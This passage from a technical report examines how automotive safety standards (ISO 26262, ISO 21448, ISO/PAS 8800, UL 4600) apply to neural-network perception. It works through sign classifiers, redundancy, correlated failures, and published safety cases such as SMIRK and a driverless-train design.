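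A passed test is also less informative for a learned component. Abrecht and colleagues describe how two networks can do equally well on the measure that training optimises but have completely different weaknesses. For example, two sign classifiers could both be right on 95% of signs, with one failing mostly at dusk and the other mostly on tilted signs. In Cambridge research cited by Ladkin, the order of the training data changed a network's behaviour, which suggests that such differences can arise by chance.

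An assessor can ask the developer to train the network several times from different random starting points and compare the errors in each condition. If the errors differ widely, the training data and the requirements don't determine the network's behaviour, and test results for one version are weak evidence about another.

A developer can still apply ISO 26262 to the program that runs the network and to simple functions around it. Werling and colleagues accept that the network itself will sometimes violate its requirements. They describe the violations with a variable, such as the distance at which a sensor first detects an obstacle, and use simulation to estimate the resulting risk. This departs from the principle of resolving every error, but the developer must at least state the size and frequency of the remaining errors.

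### Errors without a nameable cause

Developers applying ISO 21448 search for triggering conditions that people can describe, such as low sun or snow. Networks can also fail after changes that would not mislead a person, which Abrecht and colleagues call brittleness. They cite an experiment in which a network falsely detected a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey. In video, a network may detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although the image has hardly changed.

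An analyst could name the guitar afterwards but would hardly have put it on a list beforehand. The list could also be correct and still not help much, because conditions can matter only in combination. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with invented data for a sensor that has to detect a car partly blocking the lane. They generate the detection distance y from this formula:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

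The variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the blocking car's sideways position, its angle, and the approaching car's speed. Each is −1 at its low setting and +1 at its high one. The two terms that contain the angle cancel out at low speed, so the angle seems irrelevant, but at high speed they add up to −4x₂, which is a strong effect.

In one example, 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time from its low setting did not reveal the effect of the angle, but 96 experiments covering all combinations of high and low settings did. A sign classifier could similarly recognize tilted signs and signs in low sun, but fail when a sign is tilted and the sun is low.

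In another illustrative example, the named factors explain only about half of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the rest looks like noise. A developer in this position knows which conditions make errors more likely but can't predict individual errors.

The cause of an error also affects which standard applies, even when the weakness in the network is the same. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that misses a stop sign because of a patch designed to mislead it. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so this deliberate attack belongs under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. If an ordinary sticker has the same effect, ISO 21448 applies.

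Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, therefore propose a combined analysis of safety and security. They apply it to five limitations of neural networks:

| Limitation | Example of a threat | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | Somebody puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
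| Poor robustness | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road to the network | High |
| Poor explainability | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | An attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Poor efficiency | Rapid changes of scene slow the network down | Medium or low |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data. Their method also applies ISO 26262 beyond its intended use, which is to rate hazardous events on the road. An inability to debug a network is not such an event, so an ASIL for it is hard to interpret. Their point that one weakness can cause both accidents and successful attacks is convincing even without the ratings.

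An assessor can check whether named conditions explain the errors by asking the developer to assign every error in a test to a condition, then looking for the same conditions among the correct outputs. Suppose the developer blames shadows for 10 of the sign classifier's 50 errors, but 300 of the correctly classified images also have shadows. The classifier is wrong on about 3% of signs in shadow, which is below its overall error rate of 5%, so shadows don't explain the errors.

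The final validation under ISO 21448 doesn't depend on knowing what causes errors, because test drivers count false activations whatever provoked them. But developers can't systematically remove errors whose causes they can't identify, so they depend more on long test drives.

### Redundant channels that fail together

ISO 26262 lets developers share a demanding requirement between redundant elements. For example, two ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

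Werling and colleagues argue that perception channels don't meet the second condition, because every channel misses some objects. In their example design, the car brakes when at least two of three channels, based on camera, radar and lidar, request it. Each channel has to keep the original ASIL, even though the voting largely prevents an error in one channel from affecting the car.

They also calculate how much testing the redundancy could save. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. To allow for the limited data, they estimate each probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is:

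p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one encounter in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the developer would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

This saving, like any from redundancy, depends on the channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both have difficulty distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Learned channels can also share gaps in their training data. If two networks were trained on photographs without snow, both will probably do badly on snow-covered signs, even if their designs differ.

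Werling and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by training each channel on its own dataset. This should help, but datasets recorded by the same test cars on the same roads may still have the same gaps.

Combining different types of sensor helps less with stop signs because radar can't read them. A second camera network would face the same dirt, light and obstructions. A map has different weaknesses, unless somebody built it with the same classifier. If the map comes from a road authority's inventory, an advertisement that the classifier mistakes for a stop sign could appear both on the map and in the car's own detections.

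Neither Werling and colleagues nor Abrecht and colleagues measure how often separately trained networks fail together. An assessor can count how many of the signs that channel A misses are also missed by channel B. Suppose each channel misses one sign in 1,000. In a test on a million signs, A misses about 1,000. If the channels are independent, B should miss about one of those. If B misses 200 of them, both channels fail at one sign in 5,000, which is 200 times as often as the developer assumed.

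A developer can therefore detect strong correlation easily, but needs far more data to rule it out. To show with 95% confidence that B misses at most one in 1,000 of the signs that A misses, the developer needs about 3,000 signs that A misses and B detects, with none that both miss. If A misses one sign in 1,000, collecting them takes about 3 million signs. Showing directly that both channels fail together on at most one sign in a million takes about as many. Redundancy therefore reduces testing only if the developer has good reasons to expect independence other than counts of joint errors.

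Modeling the shared causes is a partial remedy. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's performance separately for the given scenario, so the difficulty of detecting a stationary object affects all three estimates. This prevents some false optimism, but only for causes the developers have found.

### Roads that change after the test

Developers who follow ISO 21448 use past test drives to estimate future risk. The standard allows for changes in road conditions by also requiring monitoring after release, but the decision to release the car still depends on data collected beforehand.

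Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two reasons why future inputs may differ from the test data. The first is that the world changes. When electric scooters appeared, many datasets contained none, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians, although they move much faster. The second is that the developer recorded the data with a different camera, in a different region or in simulation. The developer can correct the second mismatch but can't prevent the first.

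The strongest measurements come from testing detectors in new conditions. Liu and colleagues found that sign detectors performed markedly worse in a city that was not in the training data, and Patel and Jung found that uncertainty thresholds did not always transfer between conditions. Both studies are good evidence that performance can fall, but because they used research detectors, they don't show how far it would fall in a production car.

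When the limit on false braking is very strict, even a tiny change on the road can push the rate above it. Suppose a company launches an advertising campaign with red octagonal posters after the test drives have ended. If a car passes one poster per 1,000 km and the classifier classifies half of them as stop signs, the car brakes falsely once per 2,000 km, which is 250 times the limit of once per 500,000 km.

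Koopman and Widen raise a related problem that exists even if nothing changes. The hazards on public roads may have a "heavy-tailed" distribution, with very many different hazards, each extremely rare. Suppose there are 1,000 such hazards, and a car meets each one once per 100 million km. It would then meet one of them every 100,000 km on average. In a test over 1.5 million km, it would meet a hazard about 15 times, nearly always a different one. If the developer fixed every hazard found, about 985 would remain, and the risk would fall by only about 1.5%. A second test of the same length would probably reveal about 15 new hazards.

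An assessor can look for this pattern by plotting the number of kinds of error found so far against the distance driven. If the curve flattens, the tests are probably covering most of the important kinds. If each additional 100,000 km reveals as many new kinds as the last, the fleet will keep meeting untested hazards.

The usual reply is to monitor the fleet and restrict the function when something unexpected happens. Werling and colleagues describe a team that could switch the BMW system off on road sections where incidents cluster. They say the system is operating within expected norms, but they give no figures, and some of them work for BMW. Monitoring reveals a new hazard only after at least one car has encountered it. This may be acceptable if the first encounter is likely to end in a brief jolt, but not if it could end in a collision with a pedestrian.

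### Repairs with side effects

ISO 21448 describes a cycle in which developers find a weakness, improve the function and test again. This works best if each improvement affects only the weakness it is meant to fix. In handwritten software, a programmer can often change one rule and trace which other parts use it. Retraining a network can change weights throughout the network, and so change its outputs on images unrelated to the weakness.

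Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment on adversarial training, which means training a network on images designed to mislead it. Such training can make the network worse on ordinary images or less robust to some other kinds of distortion. They also warn that adding data for rare cases may affect performance on common ones. They don't say how large these effects are, so the evidence shows that side effects can happen but not that they usually matter.

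The sign classifier's average accuracy could easily hide such effects. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier with images of snow. On the same 1,000 test images, it corrects 20 of its 50 old errors and makes 15 new ones, so accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%. But if five of the new errors are false stop signs and none of the 20 corrected errors were, the braking function has become worse.

An assessor should therefore ask for an image-by-image comparison of the two versions, with the new errors sorted by type. If the developer can provide only the two averages, nobody has checked for side effects.

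Fixing an error outside the network is often better than retraining the network. For example, a filter that removes speed limits that don't exist in the country changes only those outputs. If retraining is unavoidable, the developer has to repeat the tests for the whole function, though replaying recorded sensor data can make this cheaper.

### Driving models without a separate perception output

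The ISO 21448 chain from error to harm and a performance target for the sign classifier both require a perception output in which testers can count errors, such as false stop signs.

Some developers instead use end-to-end driving models, in which one network takes in camera images and produces a planned path or commands for steering and braking. Such a model need not produce a list of signs at any stage. Testers can count how often the car fails to stop, but they can't tell directly whether the model missed the sign, recognised it but gave it too little weight, or started braking too late.

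The literature on learned perception offers little help with the problem end-to-end models pose. Abrecht and colleagues focus on separate perception networks and say end-to-end approaches bring additional challenges. Pavlitska and colleagues assume a vehicle with separate stages for sensing, perception, planning and control. Neither paper tests an end-to-end model, but no experiment is needed to confirm the problem because it follows from the design.

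A developer could add an output that lists the signs the model has recognised, but the driving may not depend on that list. For example, the model could list a stop sign correctly but brake only because the car ahead is braking. An assessor can check this by editing the sign out of recorded images and running the model again. If the sign disappears from the list but the planned braking stays the same, the accuracy of the list is poor evidence about the braking.

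ISO 21448 can still apply if the developer treats the whole driving model as one element and tests the vehicle's behaviour. However, the developer can then no longer reduce the amount of testing by testing components separately, and may have to drive the full test distance for every new version.

Another option is a separate safety channel. In the BMW framework's example, one part of the software handles normal driving, while three simpler channels check the distance to obstacles and can force an emergency stop. An end-to-end model could take over normal driving, and developers could still test the outputs of the three channels. But a distance check only protects against collisions with obstacles the channels detect, so it wouldn't make the car stop at a stop sign on an empty road.

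### Whether to apply, extend or redefine

One response to these problems is that ISO 21448 already covers learned components, because it is meant for functions that work as built but don't perform well enough. Abrecht and colleagues make the best case for this view. They list 14 safety concerns about deep learning and define each as a source of functional insufficiencies, as ISO 21448 uses the term, but they don't claim that the standard is sufficient.

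| Where the concern originates | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on how precisely anyone can describe the operating conditions; gaps in the data; changes over time |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; differences between the data and actual use |
| The network | Side effects of choices in training; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; behaviour that people can't understand |
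| Analysis and evaluation | Differences between intended, specified and learned behaviour; performance measures that ignore safety; unknown outputs in rare cases |

In one of their examples, a car encounters a new type of sign that requires it to stop. The safety concern is that the network's training data contained no similar signs. The new sign is the triggering condition, and the wrong classification is the output insufficiency. If the network misclassifies the sign as another that also requires stopping, the car behaves correctly and no hazard results. The example fits the terms of ISO 21448 without any changes to the standard.

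Abrecht and colleagues also point out that the concerns about the open world and about evaluation apply to any component of an automated driving system. Those concerns, six of the 14, would therefore remain even if programmers wrote all the perception software by hand.

The list comes from discussions among experts, and it doesn't rank the concerns or measure how often each one causes errors. It also doesn't cover networks that assign a single label to a whole image, so it applies to the sign classifier only if the classifier also has to find the signs in the camera image.

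Werling and colleagues want the standards extended mainly for cars that drive without constant supervision. They think the existing standards are adequate for systems that a driver supervises. In their example of a lane-keeping system, the driver could not control extreme steering, so an ASIL D limiter, which needs no complex perception, prevents it. The driver can probably correct a gentle drift out of the lane. A rate of, say, one such failure per 1,000 hours could then be acceptable, and road tests can show whether the system achieves it.

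Without that driver, the perception system has to meet much stricter targets. Werling and colleagues criticise ISO 21448 for being vague about how to break down an acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for its components. They say ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already derived these targets, whatever remedies it offers for learned components.

They also object that the ASIL table implies the same level of risk for each hazard, however many hazards there are. They suggest that a revised standard could link each ASIL to a failure probability and let developers set the acceptable risk separately.

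Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison of nine standards, technical reports and laws also supports the case for extension. They credit only UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, with covering all five of the network limitations they consider. Burton and McDermid (2023) say in *Closing the gaps* that greater automation and the use of AI create uncertainty in safety assurance, particularly for the risks that ISO 21448 addresses.

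The BMW framework is important evidence because it supported the release and regulatory approval of an actual product. Its published calculations use simplified, illustrative numbers, so outsiders can't use them to verify how safe the system is. If BMW could fill the gaps with established statistical methods, companies may not need to wait for new standards, although smaller developers would benefit from clearer instructions.

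Koopman and Widen propose a new definition of safety that would require a vehicle to satisfy a set of constraints, usually including an acceptable level of risk. They argue that a low total risk can hide unacceptable patterns. For example, vehicles could halve all road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed.

They also discuss cars that roll through stop signs when the junction is clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, the cars would be breaking the law. In the United States, one manufacturer had to recall a driving system designed to do this at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

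Developers can add some constraints without changing the definition of safety. For example, they can prohibit repeated false braking at the same place, which ISO's 2019 document already treats as potentially unacceptable.

Constraints also don't remove the need to set a tolerable error rate. A learned classifier will sometimes miss a stop sign, so no developer can guarantee the car will stop at every one. Someone has to decide how many missed signs are tolerable, which is again a question of risk. Koopman and Widen partly accept this, since their constraints can include limits on risk.

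Koopman and Widen's evidence consists of real incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. These incidents show that individual systems had serious gaps, but not that a different definition of safety would have prevented the incidents. They acknowledge that human drivers make similar mistakes, and they present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

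For a car with an attentive driver, applying ISO 21448 with explicit error limits seems adequate. For a car without an attentive driver, the case for extending the standards is strong. Whether the standards also need a new definition of safety depends partly on the heavy tail of rare hazards. If fleets keep finding new hazards at a constant rate, it becomes very hard to defend the presumption that developers can reduce risk to a reasonable level before release. Companies with large fleets could measure this rate, and publishing the results would help settle the disagreement.

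### Which failures matter for an inventory

Burton and Herd (2023) argue that how well anyone can demonstrate the safety of a learned function depends on the complexity of the task and its environment, the data and the model. They suggest treating each as a continuum. A sign inventory is a comparatively simple case, because the task is narrow and staff have time to check the results.

Several of the seven failures therefore matter little to a road authority. Staff can correct a wrong entry without knowing why the classifier made the error. They don't need to inspect the network's weights, because they can measure the list's quality directly with a random audit. Incomplete specifications cause occasional disputes, such as whether a temporary sign belongs on the list, but staff can settle these. End-to-end driving models are irrelevant because an inventory has to be a list of signs.

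Changes in the inputs matter more, so the authority should repeat its audit for each new area and each new camera.

If the authority surveys the same roads every year and retrains the classifier between surveys, some signs will seem to have changed only because the new version labels them differently. Running the new version on last year's photographs would reveal most of these false changes before anyone sends out a crew.

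If the authority uses a second network to check the first, and the two had similar training, both may give the same wrong label. Staff who review only the disagreements will miss these errors. The authority should therefore draw its audit sample from all entries, including those on which the networks agree.

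## Designing the system and arguing that it is safe

If the car in the example braked every time the classifier falsely detected a stop sign, it would do so about every 21 km, but the limit is once per 500,000 km. Retraining alone is unlikely to close a gap that large, so the developer also has to design the rest of the system to prevent most errors from triggering the brakes, or to limit the harm when one does. The developer then presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

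### Containing errors outside the classifier

Every measure that contains some of the classifier's errors also brings new ones.

| Measure | Error it contains | Error it brings |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the force or duration of braking | Long, hard braking for a sign that isn't there | Too little braking at a real stop sign |
| A restriction on where the function works | Errors in conditions that the classifier handles badly | The car wrongly concludes that it is within the permitted conditions |
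| Handing control to the driver | Readings that the system recognises as doubtful | The driver reacts too late |
| A different sensor, or a map | False reports from only one source | A real sign that one source misses no longer makes the car brake |
| A check by conventional software | Readings that break a simple rule | The software rejects a real sign that breaks the rule |

The developer could cap the braking so that each activation reduces the speed by only 10 km/h instead of 50 km/h. In the simplified car-following calculation, if the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s, the gap then shrinks by about 4 m instead of 21 m. But a car that approaches a real stop sign at 50 km/h will enter the junction at 40 km/h unless its driver brakes. The developer also has to prevent repeated activations, because five in a row would reduce the speed by the same 50 km/h.

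**Restricting the conditions.** In an earlier example, 5% of driving took place in heavy rain, which caused two thirds of the errors. Switching the function off in heavy rain would prevent those errors, but drivers would lose its help when stopping distances are longest. The restriction can also fail if a component misjudges the conditions, as in Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off example.

**Handing over to the driver.** A car at 50 km/h covers the last 80 m before a stop sign in under six seconds. If the system gets doubtful readings for two seconds before it alerts the driver, 52 m remain. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 40 m to stop. One who reacts in 2.5 s needs 54 m and stops about 2 m past the line. Handover also doesn't help when the system is confident but wrong, because nothing triggers an alert.

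A map can serve as a second source for stop signs, which radar can't read. Suppose the car brakes only if the classifier reports a stop sign and the map lists one within 50 m. If the car passes one outdated map entry per 1,000 km, 0.01% of its distance is within 50 m of one. If false reports are spread evenly along the road, one coincides with an outdated entry about every 210,000 km. The map therefore reduces false braking by a factor of 10,000, but the rate is still more than twice the limit.

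The car misses more stop signs if it brakes only when both the classifier and the map report one. The classifier misses 20% of stop signs. If the map lacks 2% of them, and the two kinds of error are independent, the car fails to respond to 21.6%. Braking when either source reports a sign would reduce this to 0.4%, but every false report would once again make the car brake.

Conventional software can catch some of a learned perception component's errors. For example, a stop sign at the roadside gets closer at the car's own speed, while one on the back of a moving lorry does not. A short handwritten program can use this difference to reject the lorry's sign, and engineers can review and test that program in the usual way under ISO 26262. The check fails when the lorry is stationary, and checks of this kind catch only the errors that somebody thought of.

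### A driverless train that uses learning only for perception

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these measures in a design for freight trains that run without staff on ordinary, open track. In train protection, the design uses learned components only for perception, such as detecting obstacles and reading signals. A conventional control program decides when to brake. If an obstacle is far away, the program slows the train in case the obstacle moves away, then stops the train if it doesn't, using the emergency brakes if necessary. If perception fails, the train slows down or a person takes over, remotely or on board.

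Because engineers can fully specify the control program, they can certify it under the existing European railway standards. Those standards give no guidance on learned components, so Peleska and colleagues propose assessing the perception modules under UL 4600 as well.

The obstacle detector has three layers:

1. A channel consists of a camera and a program that recognises obstacles. One channel could use a neural network and another handwritten image processing.
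2. A module compares two channels. If either reports an obstacle, the module reports one too.
3. A voter compares three modules. If they disagree, the train makes an emergency stop.

An obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it, leaving aside faults in the voters and other hardware. Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade the images, twice a day. If all channels fail independently, the rates are:

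| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so two modules narrowly exceed it and three fall below it by a factor of almost 300. The inputs are estimates that railway experts considered plausible, not measurements from a train. The design is limited to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

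#### How much depends on independence

With two encounters a day, the tolerable rate is one missed obstacle in about 830,000. If all six channels miss one obstacle in 100,000, such as a person in dark clothing at night, the train misses obstacles at about eight times the tolerable rate, however well the channels detect everything else.

Peleska and colleagues argue in several ways that the channels are independent. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. The cameras should detect fog or a sandstorm from their images, and at least one channel should then report a failure. For the recognition programs, they propose using an algorithm to identify the pixels that led each channel to its result, then a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets depend on each other. If they do, the developer retrains the network on different data or changes its structure.

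This test seems too indirect. One channel may recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, but both could still miss a vehicle covered in snow. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be more convincing, but when Peleska and colleagues wrote, there was no public image database of railway obstacles to use for the count.

Under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. The standard doesn't support multiplying the error rates of learned channels together, which is why Peleska and colleagues consider UL 4600 and ISO 21448 essential for certification.

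#### Why a car can't copy the voting

In this design, false alarms reduce only the train's availability. The signalling system keeps other trains off its section of track, so a train that stops unnecessarily is unlikely to be hit from behind. Stopping is therefore a reasonable response to any disagreement.

A car has no such protection. If each of the six channels reported a non-existent obstacle once per 100 hours, and the car stopped for every report, it would stop about every 17 hours. At an average of 50 km/h, that is once per 830 km, or 600 times the limit for false braking in the example. A car maker can still confine learning to perception and certify the braking software conventionally, but it needs a voting rule that limits both false and missed detections.

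### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which requires less formal agreement than a full standard. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe vehicle behavior that could result from wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements.

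The document focuses on machine learning but doesn't describe particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so a developer who uses a learned program to label training images needs other criteria for deciding whether to trust the tool.

ISO plans to revise the document. In June 2026, the document's project page listed its status as "International Standard to be revised", but still classified it as a publicly available specification and named no successor. The page therefore doesn't show whether the next edition will be a full standard.

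Each phase of the lifecycle produces evidence. The table follows the summary by Hawkins (2025) in the BSI guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*.

| Phase | What the developer has to do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Define the possible inputs, and trace each requirement to a need of the larger system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of errors | The definition of inputs, the requirements and a list of known weaknesses |
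| Design | Justify the choice of AI technology, and reduce the risk from its remaining errors | The architecture, the development process and the implemented component |
| Data | Look for gaps in the data that could violate a safety requirement, and write requirements to prevent or mitigate them | The data requirements and a safety analysis of the data |
| Verification and validation | Test the AI component alone, then the integrated AI system, then its effect in the larger system | Test reports, with a pass or fail criterion for each test case |

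The phases form a loop. If tests show that the classifier fails in dense fog, the developer can collect more images, change the design or ask that the vehicle not operate in such fog. The developer still has to comply with ISO 26262 for hardware faults and ordinary programming mistakes.

The results of all phases feed into an assurance argument. ISO's document has a chapter on these arguments, with sections on categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument.

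### From a missed stop sign to a training image

Hawkins's guide takes a detector for traffic signs in an automated vehicle through one pass of this lifecycle. Its stop-sign requirements become more technical at each level:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector | Detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m, limit false detections, and locate signs to within 1.2 m |
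| Trained model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, across specified ranges of rain, fog, light, obstruction and damage |
| Data | Use images that resemble those from the vehicle's camera, show only signs found in the UK, have accurate boxes, include equal numbers of each sign and cover each viable combination of conditions |

The 80 m limit has to leave enough distance for the vehicle to stop comfortably from its top speed, with its worst braking on a bad road. The 95% figure depends on how many frames the decision software needs for each sign. Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of missed signs, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. This fits Werling and colleagues' criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already derived such targets.

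Like Pai's limit per image, the 95% requirement doesn't rule out a detector that misses the same 5% of signs in every frame. The argument therefore also needs a requirement for detection over a vehicle's whole approach to a sign.

#### Two ambiguous requirements

The requirement on false detections is that, where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. At 30 frames a second, a detector could then report almost 18 false stop signs a minute. It could also mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. In that case, a detector that reported one in every frame with 98% confidence would comply. An assessor should not accept a requirement that can be tested in such different ways.

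The score for the trained model has a different problem, because detectors with very different errors can have the same average precision:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs found | 90% | 100% |
| Reports that are correct, at every threshold | 100% | 90% |
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both detectors reach the required score of 0.90, but detector A finds only 90% of stop signs and so violates the requirement to detect them in 95% of frames. Detector B finds them all, but one in ten of its reports is false. Hawkins says that the developer must justify why the chosen score satisfies the detector's requirements. That seems impossible for 0.90 alone, since detector A reaches it and still violates a requirement. Keeping separate limits for missed signs, false reports and position would be simpler.

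#### Whether the data meet the requirements

In the guide's example, the developer has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, recorded in Germany with a different camera from the vehicle's. The developer argues that the cameras are comparable and have the same resolution, removes signs that don't exist in the UK, and checks a random sample of the bounding boxes. To balance the data, it merges rare wildlife warning signs into one class and discards surplus images of speed limit signs. It adds synthetic images to make up for a shortage of images taken in heavy rain.

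Removing foreign signs leaves other differences between the two countries. Germans drive on the right, so most signs stand on the opposite side of the road from those in Britain. A detector can learn such patterns along with the sign's appearance, and the data requirements contain no explicit check for this.

The requirement to cover each viable combination of conditions is also demanding. The guide specifies four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The developer has about 1,200 images per class on average, so a typical sign has fewer images than there are combinations. Some combinations won't occur, but an assessor should ask how many remain and how many of those have no images.

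#### Choosing and testing the model

The developer starts from a network previously used in an automated truck and trains many candidates. The developer then selects the candidate with the best trade-off between falsely detected and missed signs from those that pass an internal test, and records the reasons for the choice.

People who didn't work on the model then create a separate set of images to verify it. They add extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In the published result, the chosen model keeps a score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale.

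That result is useful only if somebody converts the scale to visibility in real fog. If 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of 200 m, the model may fail on a motorway on an ordinary autumn morning. Hawkins also wants the component to be at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver, but the guide contains no measurement of how well human drivers do this.

The five parts of the final argument cover the scope, the requirements for the model, the data, the choice of model and the verification. Hawkins says it illustrates a single pass through steps that a full development would repeat many times. It illustrates well how to connect a training image to a hazard, but it doesn't show that a particular vehicle misses few enough stop signs.

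### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can inspect

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The software and images are also public. The researchers stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verification, and deployment in the larger system. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, and the process produces 34 items of evidence.

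#### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK combines several of the design measures:

1. Radar detects an object that the car would reach in under four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector rejects images that differ too much from the training data.
4. Handwritten rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If the remaining confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

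All five steps have to succeed, which reduces false braking but adds ways to miss a pedestrian. If the radar misses somebody, the software never checks the camera image.

The anomaly detector also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after it rejects an object once, the car won't brake for that object, whatever later images show. If the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each image of a real pedestrian, then over 40 images (four seconds at ten images a second), the car could ignore up to a third of the pedestrians it approaches. Borg and colleagues also had to switch the detector off for objects closer than 10 m, because its results at that range were highly unreliable.

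#### The requirements and their origin

The main performance requirements are:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It makes false detections in at most 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one image.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 cm.

The limit for sequences is a strength, and it is stricter than it looks. If misses are independent, a component that misses 7% of images will miss two or more out of five in about 4% of sequences, which is above the 1% limit. To meet the limit, the component can miss only about 3.3% of images.

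The origin of the numbers is a weakness. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of collisions, and they based other limits on earlier research. They checked that 93% was suitable for SMIRK through a feasibility analysis and system tests.

The limit on false detections is 0.1% per image. If the car approaches a harmless object for four seconds, a component at this limit has a 4% chance of at least one false detection, assuming errors are independent. Without the anomaly detector and the rules, the car could brake for about one such object in 25. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the car meets such objects and how many false detections the later checks remove.

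#### How far the evidence reaches

SMIRK works only on simulated rural roads, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no more than one pedestrian. The researchers chose these conditions to keep the safety case manageable, but it was still large.

There is no other traffic either, so no vehicle can hit the car from behind if it brakes needlessly. Borg and colleagues consider false braking potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract, but tests in these conditions can only measure how often SMIRK does it, not what would happen in traffic.

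The images show eight simulated people: three in the development data, two in an internal test and three in the final verification. The only child is in the verification set, so the network has to recognise a child without having trained on one. Keeping the people separate makes the test stricter than sharing them across the sets, but three is a very small sample of the people a car might meet.

The researchers used five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, as the objects that should not make the car brake. They call this a major limitation of the simulator. A detector that ignores a cube may still make the car brake for a statue or a life-size picture of a person.

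They also found the object detection results hard to interpret. In one image, the network correctly found a pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one, so this counted as a false detection, although braking would have been right. The braking itself therefore has to be tested as well. For this, the researchers reduced 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and direction to 25 scenarios in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. Like any test of pairs, this could miss an error that requires three particular settings at once.

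SMIRK predates ISO/PAS 8800, but its approach is still used. In BSI's example, Hawkins, the first author of the AMLAS guidance, uses much the same stages and the same three kinds of dataset, and links them to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. SMIRK remains useful because an assessor can trace a complete argument down to individual images.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the AI inside a vehicle. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 deal with the whole automated system.

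UL 4600 is built around the safety case. According to Peleska and colleagues, a developer identifies the hazards that come from removing the human operator, describes where the system will operate, and shows how each stage from sensing to braking contributes to those hazards. For perception, the developer must show that the false positive and false negative rates are acceptable. The standard sets no numerical targets for these rates, so the developer has to derive them.

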